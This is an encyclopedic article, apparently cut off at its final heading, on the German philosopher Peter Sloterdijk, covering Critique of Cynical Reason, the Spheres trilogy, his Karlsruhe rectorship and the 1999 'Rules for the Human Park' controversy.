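# Peter Sloterdijk: career and main works

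## How did Sloterdijk come to write Critique of Cynical Reason, and what does it argue?

Peter Sloterdijk, born in Karlsruhe on 26 June 1947, is a German philosopher and essayist. He became widely known in 1983 with *Critique of Cynical Reason* (*Kritik der zynischen Vernunft*), a nearly thousand-page book on cynicism in modern society, and has published dozens of books since. He taught philosophy and aesthetics at the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, which he led from 2001 to 2015, according to the biographical note in the Collège de France's *Peter Sloterdijk* (2023).

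### A thesis on Weimar lives

Sloterdijk studied philosophy, German literature and history in Munich, then moved to Hamburg and wrote his doctorate under Klaus Briegleb, the editor of Heinrich Heine's works. His thesis was on autobiography in the Weimar Republic, the German democracy between the defeat of 1918 and Hitler's rise to power in 1933. The Munich publisher Hanser released it as a book in 1978.

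Goodreads dates Sloterdijk's degree to 1975, but the Japanese union library catalogue CiNii lists his *Literatur und Organisation von Lebenserfahrung* (1978) as the revision of a thesis, "Hamburg, 1976". Cataloguers usually copy such notes from the book itself, so 1976 is better supported. The dates could both be right if he passed his examination in one year and deposited the text in the next.

Sloterdijk began with high hopes for autobiography. According to Urválek's *„Nicht ganz schlecht für einen Philosophen“* (2017), he planned a literary counterpart to *Öffentlichkeit und Erfahrung* ("Public Sphere and Experience"), a work of social theory by Oskar Negt and Alexander Kluge. He wanted to see how people turn their experiences into a meaningful story, especially when social contradictions have pushed them into a conflict they must somehow settle. One of his chapter titles translates as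 "Flight from the erotic catastrophe into war".

Along the way he changed his mind about how much autobiographers know. In his introduction he admits that he had approached these lives as if their whole purpose were to become self-knowledge. He came to think that people reflect only in bursts, when a crisis or a contradiction forces them to, and that their understanding lags behind their experience. What they write about themselves is therefore incomplete or distorted, and neither Marxism nor psychoanalysis has words for all that they leave out. He suggested that some of it survives only in feelings, gestures and the body.

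Urválek finds much of Sloterdijk's later thinking in this. Sloterdijk was already losing faith in criticism that works by unmasking people and already treating the body as a source of knowledge, and he built the 1983 book on both ideas. He also described a child's first school as an "atmospheric" living space that produces and compels experiences, which sounds like an early sketch for his trilogy *Spheres*. Urválek adds that Sloterdijk would probably dislike this way of reading him, since he had complained in the thesis about autobiographers who search their childhood only for signs of the adult.

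Literary scholars gave the book a mixed reception. Briegleb and others who studied literature as social history cited it often, but they were a close circle who cited one another, and Sloterdijk later wrote a chapter for their joint history of Weimar literature. Specialists in autobiography were less enthusiastic. In 1989 Günter Niggl credited Sloterdijk with stressing more than his predecessors that a writer organises experience into literature, but found that he mostly presented the experiences and seldom analysed how whole works organise them. Martina Wagner-Egelhaaf recognised in it the 1970s language of experience and personal concern. Niggl's criticism seems fair, and Sloterdijk was becoming more interested in the experiences than in how literary works organise them.

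### Pune

From 1978 to 1980, Sloterdijk stayed in Pune, India, at the ashram of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, the spiritual teacher later known as Osho. The journalist Diez (2009), in *Peter Sloterdijk*, calls this his decisive formative experience, more important than anything at a German university. Nearly thirty years later, Sloterdijk summed it up by saying, "One lives under a brighter sky."

Sloterdijk admired Rajneesh and once called him "the Wittgenstein of religion", as Hans-Jürgen Heinrichs reminded him in an interview reproduced in *Selbstversuch* (2021), from the library-lending service Onleihe. Ludwig Wittgenstein had studied language through the "games" in which people use it. Rajneesh, on this account, let his followers play at religions because one can investigate a religion only by trying it out, which theoretical criticism never does. But Sloterdijk also said in the interview that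 nobody who has really gone through the Enlightenment can still speak as a direct medium of the divine.

It is hard to say how much Sloterdijk's time in Pune influenced *Critique of Cynical Reason*, but the book's portrait of Diogenes certainly shows the same preference for trying things out over arguing about them.

### The argument

Sloterdijk dates his preface to *Critique of Cynical Reason* (English translation, 1987) "Munich, Summer 1981". That year was the bicentenary of Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, and he jokes about the six hundred Kant experts who met in Mainz to mark the anniversary. He also traces his reverence for philosophy to his grandmother, a teacher's daughter, who used to tell the family with pride that Kant had written that book.

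His serious reason for writing was the state of the West German left. Its philosophical school was Critical Theory, the work of Theodor Adorno, Max Horkheimer and their Frankfurt colleagues, who held that modern reason had become an instrument of domination. Sloterdijk thinks their criticism drew its force from the pain of sensitive people, who feel that the world is wrong before they can prove it. In the 1960s many young Germans shared that pain because they were finding out what their parents had done or approved. By 1981, he thought, this sensitivity had turned into refusal and gloom, and he wanted a criticism that would cheer people up.

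Sloterdijk begins by questioning an assumption shared by critics of ideology from the Enlightenment to Marx's heirs, that people will act differently once they are shown that their beliefs are false and serve the powerful. These critics dealt with lies, errors and ideology in the strict sense, meaning beliefs that a social order systematically distorts. In each case they assumed that the audience did not yet know the truth. Sloterdijk adds cynicism as a fourth case, in which the audience already knows. A cynical official learns nothing new when told that his office does harm, because he realized it years ago and kept working there anyway.

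Sloterdijk therefore defines cynicism as "enlightened false consciousness", the definition for which the book is best known. He acknowledges that the phrase looks like a contradiction, but explains that people have learned the lessons of enlightenment without putting them into practice, and perhaps could not have done so. They act against their own better knowledge because circumstances and the instinct for self-preservation lead them to carry on. They also have excuses ready, such as that somebody else would do the job anyway and might do it worse. Sloterdijk calls this consciousness "reflexively buffered" because people have already heard and absorbed the objections, so repeating them has no effect. He writes that counter-enlightenment quietly begins at an income of two thousand marks a month after tax.

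Sloterdijk's modern cynics are ordinary professionals in boardrooms, parliaments, faculties, law firms and editorial offices. The ancient cynic was a conspicuous loner, but the modern one is "a mass figure" who blends in. Sloterdijk describes him as a borderline melancholic who controls his depression well enough to keep working.

Sloterdijk contrasts the modern cynic with the ancient Cynics, and uses two German spellings to distinguish them. *Zynismus* is the ordinary modern word. He reserves *Kynismus*, "kynicism" in English, for the cheeky, bodily resistance to power of the ancient Cynics, above all Diogenes of Sinope, who lived in a tub and told Alexander the Great to get out of his sunlight. When Plato won applause for defining the human being as a featherless biped, Diogenes plucked a rooster, carried it into Plato's school and announced that here was Plato's human. Sloterdijk thinks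 Diogenes was right not to offer a rival definition, since a debate in words already favours those who rank ideas above bodies, and Socrates could beat any materialist he drew into conversation. Diogenes made his case for the body through how he lived, eating, urinating and masturbating in the Athenian marketplace.

This kind of plain speaking can also serve the powerful, and Sloterdijk calls cynicism cheekiness that has changed sides. His example is Lucian, an educated satirist of the second century who later took a salaried post in the Roman administration. When Peregrinus, a wandering kynic, burned himself to death in public at the Olympic Games, Lucian described the scene as farce and urged his disciples to jump into the fire after him. Sloterdijk concedes that Diogenes would also have found the suicide absurd, but argues that Diogenes laughed at the powerful, while Lucian entertained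 them by mocking their critics. He then traces the conflict between kynicism and cynicism through the army, the state, sexuality, medicine, religion and the pursuit of knowledge.

Sloterdijk twice describes an episode that shows both how the distinction between kynicism and cynicism works and where it is hard to apply. In 1969, shortly before his death, Adorno was about to begin a lecture in Frankfurt when demonstrators kept him from the podium, and some of the women among them bared their breasts at him. By the reasoning of the Diogenes chapter, this was a kynical act. The students offered no proposition that Adorno could refute. They used their bodies as the argument in a room where people only talked, and he was left speechless. Sloterdijk accordingly casts them as Diogenes and Adorno as the idealist Socrates. Yet in the preface he calls the same scene "cynicism in action", because the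 students were humiliating the man who had taught most of them what criticism was, and he says that right and wrong were inextricably mixed in it.

That is honest, but it gives the reader no test for telling a kynic from a cynic. The literary scholar Andreas Huyssen takes this criticism further in his foreword to the translation. He writes that Sloterdijk never really asks what kynics do to the people they laugh at, and that the kynic may turn out to be a cynic in disguise. He also finds that women hardly figure in the scheme. The students in the lecture hall are an exception, but Sloterdijk discusses them mainly as bodies.

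The historical case takes up almost a quarter of the book and returns to the Weimar Republic, the period of Sloterdijk's thesis. He regards it as the time when cynicism first came to dominate a whole culture. Soldiers came home from a lost war to a society that was modernising quickly and could not tell them what any of it was for. His evidence includes the Dada artists, Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, war veterans and their artificial limbs, confidence men, and the cool, matter-of-fact novels of the later 1920s. Müller-Funk (2017) points out in *Die Weimarer Republik* that Sloterdijk was also contradicting two stories then popular on the West German left, one that mourned Weimar as a lost golden age of art and one that took its revolutionaries as models.

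Sloterdijk wrote about Weimar with the present in mind. He writes that fascism was Weimar's first descendant and "us" the second. He argues that because philosophers had dismissed fascist ideology as too shallow to deserve their attention, they had missed how a mixture of half-believed opinion and cold calculation can take hold of a country. The parallel with the 1980s is the weaker part of his argument. Huyssen objects that Sloterdijk never works it out in detail, and that without such a comparison a reader may conclude that the catastrophe will inevitably happen again. Sloterdijk rejects that conclusion in his closing pages, where he falls back on Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, "dare to know".

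### Reception and sales

The book was an immediate success. Huyssen reports that it sold more than 40,000 copies within a few months, while critics in the liberal newspapers compared Sloterdijk to Nietzsche, Schopenhauer and Spengler. But much of the left attacked the book as faddish, irrationalist and politically reactionary.

Jürgen Habermas, the leading heir of Critical Theory, praised Sloterdijk, though the two would quarrel publicly in 1999. In the passage that the publisher Suhrkamp quotes, Habermas says that hardly anyone could surpass Sloterdijk in describing the experiences of a generation, and that Sloterdijk had recovered "a piece of truth" from the rubble of the ideals of 1968. Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, so this one probably omits any reservations Habermas had.

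Four years later Suhrkamp published a volume of responses, *Peter Sloterdijks »Kritik der zynischen Vernunft«* (Kallscheuer, Niehues-Pröbsting and colleagues, 1987). Its thirteen contributors included Michael Eldred, who translated the *Critique* into English, the French philosopher Jacques Bouveresse, and Heinrich Niehues-Pröbsting, who wrote the study of Diogenes that Sloterdijk had named as the best on its subject. Most of them used the *Critique* as a starting point for their own essays. By then, the publisher noted, some readers were calling Sloterdijk's work a cult book.

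The objection that has lasted is to the book's central term, "cynicism". Müller-Funk argues that Sloterdijk uses it to cover melancholy, nihilism and general discontent, and then finds cynics everywhere. He counts Talleyrand and Metternich as cynics, but not Hitler and most of his followers, because they believed what they said. He considers the novelist Joseph Roth sad rather than cynical. He also objects on logical grounds that nobody could truthfully say "I am the bearer of an enlightened but false consciousness", because seeing that one's consciousness is false already corrects it.

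Sloterdijk had anticipated part of this. He admits early in the book that calling cynicism universal and diffuse "violates normal usage", and he includes melancholy in his definition, which therefore allows for sad cynics. He also has an answer to the logical point, which is that the falseness he describes lies in what people do. "I know this is wrong and I shall do it again on Monday" is a coherent sentence, and plenty of people could say it sincerely.

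Sloterdijk has more difficulty with Hitler. He can reply that fascist ideology was a patchwork its makers treated as a tool, which may well be true of some of them. But that does not make cynics of the millions who believed in it, and a concept that covers both believers and people who see through everything explains little about either. Huyssen sensibly narrows the claim. He suspects that this kind of cynicism is less common than Sloterdijk claims, but thinks the description fits very well the professional men and intellectuals who had been young in the 1960s and were now, around forty, moving into positions of influence. Despite his objections, Müller-Funk considers Critique of Cynical Reason the best book Sloterdijk has written.

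Suhrkamp calls Sloterdijk's *Kritik der zynischen Vernunft* (1983) one of the biggest-selling philosophical books of the twentieth century. The editors of Osho News, a website of the Rajneesh movement, call it the best-selling German work of philosophy since the Second World War in their introduction to the essay by Diez. Neither gives a number. The firmest figure is still Huyssen's 40,000 for the first months. Suhrkamp reached the twenty-first printing in 2018, having merged the original two volumes into one from the seventeenth onwards, and lists past or present publishers in more than twenty languages. Print runs vary too much to calculate total sales from the number of printings. The printings do show that the book has sold steadily for decades, which is enough to support Suhrkamp's claim, but ranking it first would also require sales totals for its rivals.

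### The freelance years

Sloterdijk was a freelance writer through the 1980s, before his appointment at Karlsruhe. After the *Critique*, he turned to fiction. *Der Zauberbaum* ("The Magic Tree", 1985), which he subtitled an epic essay on the philosophy of psychology, places the origin of psychoanalysis in 1785, some seventy years before Sigmund Freud was born. A short book on Nietzsche followed in 1986.

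In 1988 Sloterdijk published his Frankfurt lectures on poetics as *Zur Welt kommen – zur Sprache kommen* ("Coming into the World, Coming to Language"). In them he returned to the question of his thesis, how a person can tell the story of his life when he did not consciously witness its beginning. According to Urválek, much of Sloterdijk's later philosophy is a search for a language flexible enough to follow people as they arrive in the world, wake to it and turn away again.

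*Eurotaoismus* (1989) is a critique of what Sloterdijk calls political kinetics, and its French and English translators gave it a plainer title, infinite mobilisation. The original title is a joke on readers who expected Eastern wisdom from him because he had been to Pune. According to the text that introduces the book, the syllable Tao has drifted into the "kitsch zone", and anyone who still professes it must put up with being suspected (Sloterdijk, 1989). Marx had written that philosophers have only interpreted the world and that the point is to change it. Sloterdijk's version is that philosophers have so far only suspected other people's interpretations, and that the point is to get involved with them.

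That autumn, as the East German state was collapsing, he spoke in a Munich lecture series in which speakers discussed their own country. He supported German reunification without reservation, which few West German intellectuals were then willing to do. He told them that their fear of a united Germany was partly a fear of losing the sheltered garden in which they had been free to argue.

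## What did he do at Karlsruhe, and what is the Spheres trilogy about?

Sloterdijk's freelance years ended in 1992, when he became a professor at a new school in Karlsruhe, his birthplace. During his years there he wrote the trilogy *Spheres*, his main answer to Martin Heidegger. In *Not Saved* (2001), his essays on Heidegger, he recalls walking around Bard College in New York State while wondering whether to accept an expected offer of a chair in Germany, presumably the Karlsruhe one. He came across the grave of Hannah Arendt, a former student of Heidegger's, and was astonished that a college would bury professors on its own grounds. A critical essay in The New York Review of Books retold the story in October 2017. Heidegger is buried in the country town where he grew up, away from his university, and Sloterdijk also returned to his hometown when he took the Karlsruhe job.

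### An "electronic Bauhaus"

Heinrich Klotz, a historian of art and architecture, opened the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design (HfG) on 15 April 1992. He was also founding director of the neighboring Center for Art and Media (ZKM), which combines museums with research institutes. Klotz wanted an "electronic Bauhaus", after the German design school of the 1920s. In an account of the ZKM, Wagner quotes Klotz as saying that he attached a school to it to connect the classical arts with media technology and to pass on the results of the experiments to the next generation.

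HfG Karlsruhe is a small school with about 400 students. It teaches media art, product design, communication design and exhibition design, along with a theoretical course in art history and media philosophy. Theory students must also take a practical subject, and art and design students must take some theory, so Sloterdijk taught philosophy largely to artists and designers. The school spent some years in an old brewery before moving with the ZKM into a former munitions factory in the late 1990s.

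According to the ZKM's biography, he was professor of philosophy and aesthetics at Karlsruhe from 1992 and rector from 2001 to 2015. He also headed an institute for cultural philosophy at the Academy of Fine Arts in Vienna until 2008. The ZKM dates his start there to 1993, but the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Messenger of the Rope* gives 1989. He may have begun teaching in Vienna before he took charge of the institute. A 2023 curriculum vitae from the Collège de France still lists him as teaching in Vienna, probably because the entry was left over from an older version.

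### Fourteen years as rector

Klotz died in 1999, and Sloterdijk took over after an interim rector. In an interview for DW's *Student at any age* (2011), he said that students at the school went into the "reality studio" as early as possible, sometimes in their first semester, instead of doing "academic shadowboxing". He gave the example of two students who had designed door handles in their second semester and were now selling them worldwide.

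He credited this method to Klotz, and there is little evidence that he changed the teaching much himself. The school gave up its last professorship in painting in 2004. It also kept the old German Diplom and Magister degrees while most universities were replacing them with bachelor's and master's programmes, arguing that project work does not divide into modules. In 2008 the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises German governments on universities, called the school's training concept excellent. All this suggests that as rector he protected what he had inherited. In its own short history, HfG Karlsruhe traces its approach to Klotz and the Bauhaus and does not mention Sloterdijk.

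Sloterdijk also started a set of evening-school subjects for the general public with the art theorist Bazon Brock, under the title "The Professional Citizen". He reasoned that everyone is a consumer, a patient, a citizen, a reader or viewer, and a person with questions about faith, but nobody gets any training in these roles. After two years and some rather simple exams, people could leave with a diploma as a qualified patient or a qualified religious person. The project was partly a joke. Sloterdijk called it an artistic and political initiative and said that it could not legally become part of the school.

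Sloterdijk's successors have left no clear verdict on him. Siegfried Zielinski, who became rector in 2016, asked to leave early less than two years later because he could not get his reforms through. This shows that he wanted to change the school Sloterdijk had left, but not whom he blamed. Sloterdijk kept writing while he was rector, and the Collège de France lists some two dozen books from those years, a few of them very short. He also co-hosted a television programme for ten of those years.

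### Marc Jongen

Sloterdijk's most damaging association from this period is with Marc Jongen, who worked at the school from 2003 to 2017 and was his assistant for many years. Jongen joined the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party founded by economists in 2013 to oppose the euro, which soon shifted its focus to opposing immigration. He entered the German parliament in 2017 and the European Parliament in 2024.

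Jongen said that he kept his politics separate from his academic work. But Frieze's *Chariots of Fire* pointed out in 2016 that his byline on a 2014 piece praising the AfD in the magazine *Cicero* listed his post under Sloterdijk before his party office. In an open letter in December 2015, authors in the school's book series demanded that he step down as its editor. He lost the editorship but continued teaching.

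Jongen also borrowed from Sloterdijk's vocabulary. In *Rage and Time* (2006), Sloterdijk argued that modern consumer societies neglect *thymos*, the Greek word for the proud and angry part of the soul. Jongen says that Germany is "undersupplied" with it. The New York Review of Books' *Behind the New German Right* (2016) reports that Sloterdijk has distanced himself from Jongen's "avant-garde conservatism", but paraphrases him instead of quoting him. Sloterdijk is not responsible for his assistant's party, but rejecting Jongen's label does not remove the link between their ideas, since Jongen relies on a diagnosis that Sloterdijk made first.

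### What Heidegger left out

*Spheres* appeared in three volumes between 1998 and 2004 and runs to 2,573 pages. Sloterdijk traced it to a drawing that Heidegger made for a group of psychiatrists in Zollikon, near Zurich. *Sloterdijk on Heidegger's drawing* (Progressive Geographies, 2011) reproduces a 2005 interview in which he describes its five arrows, each rushing toward a semicircular horizon. The arrows stood for *Dasein*, Heidegger's word for the kind of existence human beings have. Sloterdijk recalled that his "antenna began to buzz", and he spent the following years on what he called an archaeology of spatial thought.

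In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger argued that to exist is already to be in a world. People find themselves "thrown" into one they never chose, and they understand their lives by looking ahead, above all to their own deaths. Sloterdijk accepts that to exist is to be in a world, but asks what "in" means. He presents the trilogy as an attempt to recover a project called "Being and Space" that was implicit in Heidegger's early work.

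In the Spheres trilogy, Sloterdijk argues that people are always inside something with somebody. A sphere is a shared, protective space that people create by living together, whether as a couple or as an empire. Sutherland, in *Ontological co-belonging in Peter Sloterdijk's spherological philosophy of mediation*, explains that being in the world therefore always means being with others, and that people long to recreate the closeness they started from. Heidegger had also written that existence is always shared, but Sloterdijk puts the sharing first and starts from birth rather than from the anticipation of death.

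He even applies this theory to Heidegger's support for the Nazis, which he attributes partly to vanity and partly to Heidegger's neglect of the spaces between people. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that Sloterdijk never explains how a mistake about space could lead anyone to Hitler. The reviewer adds that the notebooks published since 2014 tie Heidegger's Nazism to his central ideas, including his view of the Jews. This seems to be Sloterdijk's weakest use of the theory.

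### Bubbles

*Bubbles* (1998) is about the smallest spheres, which hold two. Sloterdijk summarises it in *Talking to Myself about the Poetics of Space*, a 2009 interview in which he plays both parts. He starts with two people looking at each other and works backwards towards the womb. When they look at each other, he says, a space opens between them that can't be found by measuring the distance between their noses. Two people in sympathy share a space in a stronger sense, and lovers are already so much "in" each other that they don't need to ask "My place or yours?" Most animals lay their eggs in an outside place that serves as a nest, but in mammals the mother's body became the nest, which is why he calls women's bodies apartments.

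Sloterdijk goes back beyond the pair of mother and child to an earlier one, the child and the placenta. An unborn child cannot yet meet its mother as another person, because it is inside her, but it has the placenta beside it, which feeds it. Neither is a person yet, but there are already two of them, and Sloterdijk concludes that human beings start out as half of a pair. He also says the child bonds through its ears, an idea he takes from the French ear specialist Alfred Tomatis, and calls this bond a "psycho-acoustic umbilical cord".

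Birth breaks up the pair, and people then look for replacements. Everything they build to live in carries some trace of their first shelter. In a review also titled *Spheres*, Lemmens (2017) explains the social implication that solidarity comes from an early experience of closeness, and that people can recover it only by recovering something of that experience. A reviewer for The Brooklyn Rail (2012) found the idea unusually kind for a philosopher, since it explains human life by the effort to create warmth and security.

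### Globes

*Globes* (1999) moves from couples to cities, empires and religions. Sloterdijk argues that people who outgrow the family still want an enclosing space, and they enlarge it until it takes in strangers and eventually everything. The Greeks pictured the universe as a perfect ball, the cosmos, with every creature in its place inside. Later thinkers put God around it. According to Lemmens, the soul and God are the last and largest version of the pair that began with the child and the placenta.

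Sloterdijk calls these world pictures immune systems because they protected people against the thought that nothing out there cared about them. He therefore treats the history of metaphysics as a history of shelter. The shelter was vulnerable because an immune system needs an inside and an outside, and so must be finite. Once astronomers replaced the closed heavens with an infinite universe, there was no longer an outermost wall to be safe inside. Believers could keep their faith, but they had lost the picture of the world that supported it.

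The globe also has a political history. Sloterdijk counts the Greek geometers' sphere as the first globalisation, the ocean voyages from the fifteenth century as the next, and today's fast communications as the latest. Emperors had long used the sphere as a sign of power. In *Talking to Myself*, he repeats a story from Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, who had planned to crown a gigantic dome in Berlin with a swastika. In the summer of 1939, Hitler told him to put an eagle on a globe there instead. Sloterdijk saw this as a brutal attempt to bring back a world with a single centre after people could no longer believe in one.

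### Foams

In the third volume, *Foams* (2004), Sloterdijk argues that once the great ball has burst, people live in many small bubbles, pressed together as in foam. Couples, households, firms and clubs each have an inner life that outsiders cannot share, though they share walls with their neighbours. His model is the apartment block, and he remarks that if Einstein lived next door, "I would not know any more about the universe as ...".

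He does not regard this as decay. In *Talking to Myself*, he says that a world without one big house is more complicated than the old one, but that people have not needed a universal house since the Enlightenment and a stack of habitable cells is enough. In a lecture with him at Harvard, published as *Spheres and Networks. Two Ways to Reinterpret Globalization* (2009), the French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that this picture is compatible with his own, in which networks connect people and things over long distances. Latour thought the two seem to conflict only if one separates nature from society.

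The best idea in *Foams* is explication, Sloterdijk's term for how people come to notice the conditions they live in when someone learns to create or destroy them. When armies used poison gas in the First World War, they attacked the air around their enemies, so somebody had to study what makes air breathable and how to spoil it. After that, people could no longer take air for granted. Sloterdijk applies the same reasoning to space stations, where engineers must supply the living conditions that the Earth normally provides, and to Biosphere 2, the sealed greenhouse in Arizona where people tried to live in the early 1990s. Lemmens calls the book a work about the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity alters the whole planet, written before that word was common.

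In the last part of the book, Sloterdijk argues against Arnold Gehlen, a German philosopher who described human beings as deficient animals, born so helpless that they need strict institutions to survive. For Sloterdijk, helplessness is a luxury that babies have because others protect them, and pampering has driven human evolution. He defends comfort and frivolity against philosophers who admire hardship. He also admits that three-quarters of humanity is shut out of the affluent "hothouse" he describes, a large concession for a theory of human nature.

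### Is it a theory?

English-speaking academics came to the trilogy late. *Being with as making worlds* (Stuart Elden and Mendieta, 2009) introduced it to geographers before any volume had appeared in English. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books was less welcoming, and asked in what sense this "oversized scrapbook" is a theory. The reviewer complained that Sloterdijk selects facts to illustrate his generalisations and never tests them. One passage derives national cultures from shared smells, partly by pointing to a likeness between the Latin words for smell and hatred, and the reviewer noted how heavily it relies on the words "therefore" and "thus". It is also unclear what observation could disprove Sloterdijk's claim that every group shuts itself off in its own world of sound.

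Sloterdijk had given his best reply eight years earlier in *Talking to Myself*, where he interviews himself. As interviewer, he objects that many people hate small spaces, which hardly suggests that everyone longs for the womb. He answers that spherology "is not a universal theory but an explicit form of spatial interpretation". On this view, readers should judge it as they would a reading of a novel, by whether it helps them see what they had missed. Lemmens defends the style on similar lines. He thinks the jokes and silly-sounding vocabulary are deliberate and keep away anyone who wants to use the theory to gain authority.

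The reply works for *Foams*, because its account of gas warfare shows something about air that a reader can accept without any opinion about placentas. It works less well for *Bubbles*, where Sloterdijk says that people carry memories of the womb and that these shape what they build. This causal claim needs evidence. He adds that life before birth can account for both the love of wide spaces and the horror of narrow ones, but an explanation that fits both equally well doesn't explain either. He admits that the idea of a psycho-acoustic cord is exciting to those who accept the postulates and nonsense to those who do not.

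### You Must Change Your Life

In 2009 Sloterdijk published *You Must Change Your Life*, a book of more than 700 pages about practice. The title is the last line of a poem by Rainer Maria Rilke, in which someone looking at a broken statue of Apollo feels this command. The book is about what people do to themselves inside the shared shelters that *Spheres* described.

Sloterdijk describes human beings as creatures who practise. He counts any activity as practice if it makes a person better able to do the same thing next time, whether or not the person thinks of it as practice. A pianist playing scales is practising, and so is a man who loses his temper every morning. One of Sloterdijk's heroes is Carl Hermann Unthan, who was born without arms and taught himself to play the violin with his feet.

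He calls such methods *anthropotechnics*, the techniques by which people form and change themselves and one another. The word had already caused controversy in 1999, when he used it in connection with genetics in his lecture *Rules for the Human Park*. In the 2009 book it mostly means training. He argues that people in very different cultures have used mental and physical exercises to strengthen themselves against the risks of life and the certainty of death, and that practice is therefore also a kind of immune system. His examples include Stoicism, yoga, icon painting, athletics and advertising.

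From this he concludes that there are no religions, only systems of exercise that people have misunderstood. He regards prayer, fasting and monastic rules as forms of training. He thinks commentators who talk about a "return of religion" are describing people who have started to practise again. The idea fits what he had admired in Pune, where Rajneesh had his followers try religions out, and it gives a serious meaning to the diploma for qualified religious persons at Karlsruhe.

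It also explains what a history of doctrines would miss, such as why monks and athletes keep similar timetables. But believers think they are doing more than exercising. A monk might agree that forty years of prayer have trained him and still insist that he was speaking to God.

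## Which public disputes and broadcasts made him widely known?

Sloterdijk was already a bestselling author in 1999, when a lecture on humanism put him on the television news. He spent the following decade as a television host, and in 2009 he started another national argument, about income tax.

### Rules for the Human Park

Sloterdijk gave the lecture in July 1999 at Schloss Elmau, a castle in the Bavarian Alps, at a conference on philosophy after Heidegger. The heading of a Spanish translation, *Reglas para el Parque Humano*, lists two research institutes in Jerusalem as partners in the series. *Die Sloterdijk-Debatte* (Thies, 1999) gives the conference dates as 16 to 20 July. *Sobre as Regras para o parque humano de Peter Sloterdijk* (Marques, 2002) dates the lecture to 17 July, though others give the 20th. Sloterdijk had read a version of the lecture in Basel about two years earlier,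 and hardly anyone had reacted.

Sloterdijk begins with the novelist Jean Paul's remark that books are long letters to friends. Writers don't know who will read these letters, but those who do become friends of the writer and of one another. He thinks this is what humanism has always been. In ancient Rome it competed with the amphitheatre, where crowds watched men and animals kill each other. Humanists took the side of books in this contest between two media, because reading made people patient while the arena removed their restraint. By the nineteenth century, nation states required young men to study the national classics and serve in the army.

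Sloterdijk thinks this project has lost its force because radio and television have replaced books in holding societies together. In a footnote, he writes that the school may lose to television and violent films, as the ancient book lost to the theatre, unless a new "structure of cultivation" appears.

The lecture's subtitle describes it as a reply to Heidegger's *Letter on Humanism* (1946). Heidegger had blamed humanists for treating the human being as an animal with reason added, and for putting this animal in charge of everything else. He proposed that people instead listen to Being, his word for what lets anything exist for us, and watch over it like shepherds. Sloterdijk asks how a society of such listeners would organise itself. He also objects that Heidegger left out natural history. Before people could listen to Being, they had to become creatures who build houses and live in them,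 and in doing so they changed themselves.

From there he works backwards to Nietzsche and Plato. Nietzsche's Zarathustra comes home to find smaller houses, and concludes that people have turned the wolf into a dog and themselves into man's best domestic animal. Sloterdijk takes this to mean that taming had always involved some breeding, which humanists preferred not to discuss. Plato discussed it openly in the *Statesman*, where the ruler is a kind of weaver who must combine bold and moderate temperaments, because a city of bold people will start reckless wars and a city of moderate ones will give in to everybody.

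Sloterdijk discusses genetic technology in only a few sentences. He asks whether there will one day be a genetic reform of the species, whether "anthropotechnics" will come to include planning human traits, and whether people will replace the fatalism of birth with "optional birth" and "prenatal selection". He leaves these questions open, but says that once people have the power to choose, they can no longer behave as they did when they left the matter to God or chance, and so will need a code of anthropotechnics.

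### Breeding and selection

*Züchtung* is the ordinary German word for breeding plants and animals, and the Nazis had applied the idea to people. *Selektion* is worse, because it is the word for what happened on the railway platform at Auschwitz, where SS doctors sent some arriving prisoners to forced labour and the rest to the gas chambers. The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, whose Jewish family had fled the Nazis, wrote in *Die Zeit* that he could not help thinking of that platform. "Is that only my problem?" he asked, as translated in Radical Philosophy's *Flirting with fascism*. He pointed out that German has other words for choosing.

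In a note to *Règles pour le parc humain*, Sloterdijk's French translator, Olivier Mannoni, defends two of his uses of "selection", arguing that neither refers to Auschwitz. Mannoni says that "prenatal selection" is a precise technical term, and that in the other passage Sloterdijk is playing on *Lektion* (lesson) and *Selektion*, as he does on *lesen* (to read) and *auslesen* (to pick out). Mannoni is probably right about what Sloterdijk meant. But a writer who puns on a word has been thinking about how it sounds, and it is hard to believe that Sloterdijk missed what *Selektion* would sound like to Germans.

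### What the newspapers made of it

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the *Frankfurter Rundschau* were the first to report that something outrageous had happened at Elmau, but Thies recalls that they gave readers no precise details. On 2 September, *Die Zeit* published "The Zarathustra Project" by its editor Thomas Assheuer, under a line saying that Sloterdijk was demanding a genetic revision of humanity. A few days later, Reinhard Mohr wrote in *Der Spiegel* that Sloterdijk was promoting prenatal selection and that his speech had traces of fascist rhetoric. According to the Spanish translation, *Die Zeit* published the lecture on 10 September, which would mean that most people had been arguing for weeks about a text they could not read.

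Assheuer thought Sloterdijk wanted an elite of philosophers and suitable scientists to decide humanity's future, much as Plato's statesman does. *Radical Philosophy* also says he proposed "a thorough technologization of humanity through genetic manipulation", although it admits that he never discusses genetics in detail. Marques, who translated the lecture into Portuguese, finds no such proposal. He points out that Sloterdijk takes no position on what genetic techniques should be used for and never says who would write or impose the rules.

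Sloterdijk is partly responsible for the confusion. Thies observes that he does not clearly separate his reports of other authors from his own reflections. In the pages on Plato's royal breeder, it is hard to tell whether Sloterdijk is describing the idea, recommending it or warning against it. The footnote about schools and violent films also suggests that he saw some use for genetic control. Marques reads it that way, as a last attempt to reach the humanists' goal by other means.

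His later explanations were not much clearer. Van Tuinen (2011) reports in *Transgenous Philosophy* that Sloterdijk, in an open letter to Assheuer, distinguished legitimate medical improvement for individuals from illegitimate biopolitics for groups. Making this distinction at Elmau would have spared him much of the controversy. But the following year he told a Dutch magazine that one should discuss ontology and logic first and ethics afterwards. Van Tuinen, who is sympathetic to him, concludes that the call for a code, the lecture's one practical suggestion, can only have been ironic.

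Other philosophers soon joined in. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended genetic research in general and expected ethics to develop along with it. Slavoj Žižek thought such techniques would reproduce existing inequalities in a stricter form, as in the film *Gattaca*, where employers sort people by their genes. Tugendhat thought Sloterdijk had nothing to offer on the subject. The sociologist Ulrich Beck compared the lecture to a bicycle bell on an intercontinental aircraft.

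That seems a fairer complaint than the one about supermen. Marques mentions that the bioethicist Arthur Caplan soon afterwards asked in *Time* what the rules for genetic engineering should be, and that similar questions come up all the time without scandal. Caplan worried about anxious parents buying advantages for their children. This is a more likely route to eugenics than a council of philosophers, and Sloterdijk hardly considered it.

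### The letter to Habermas

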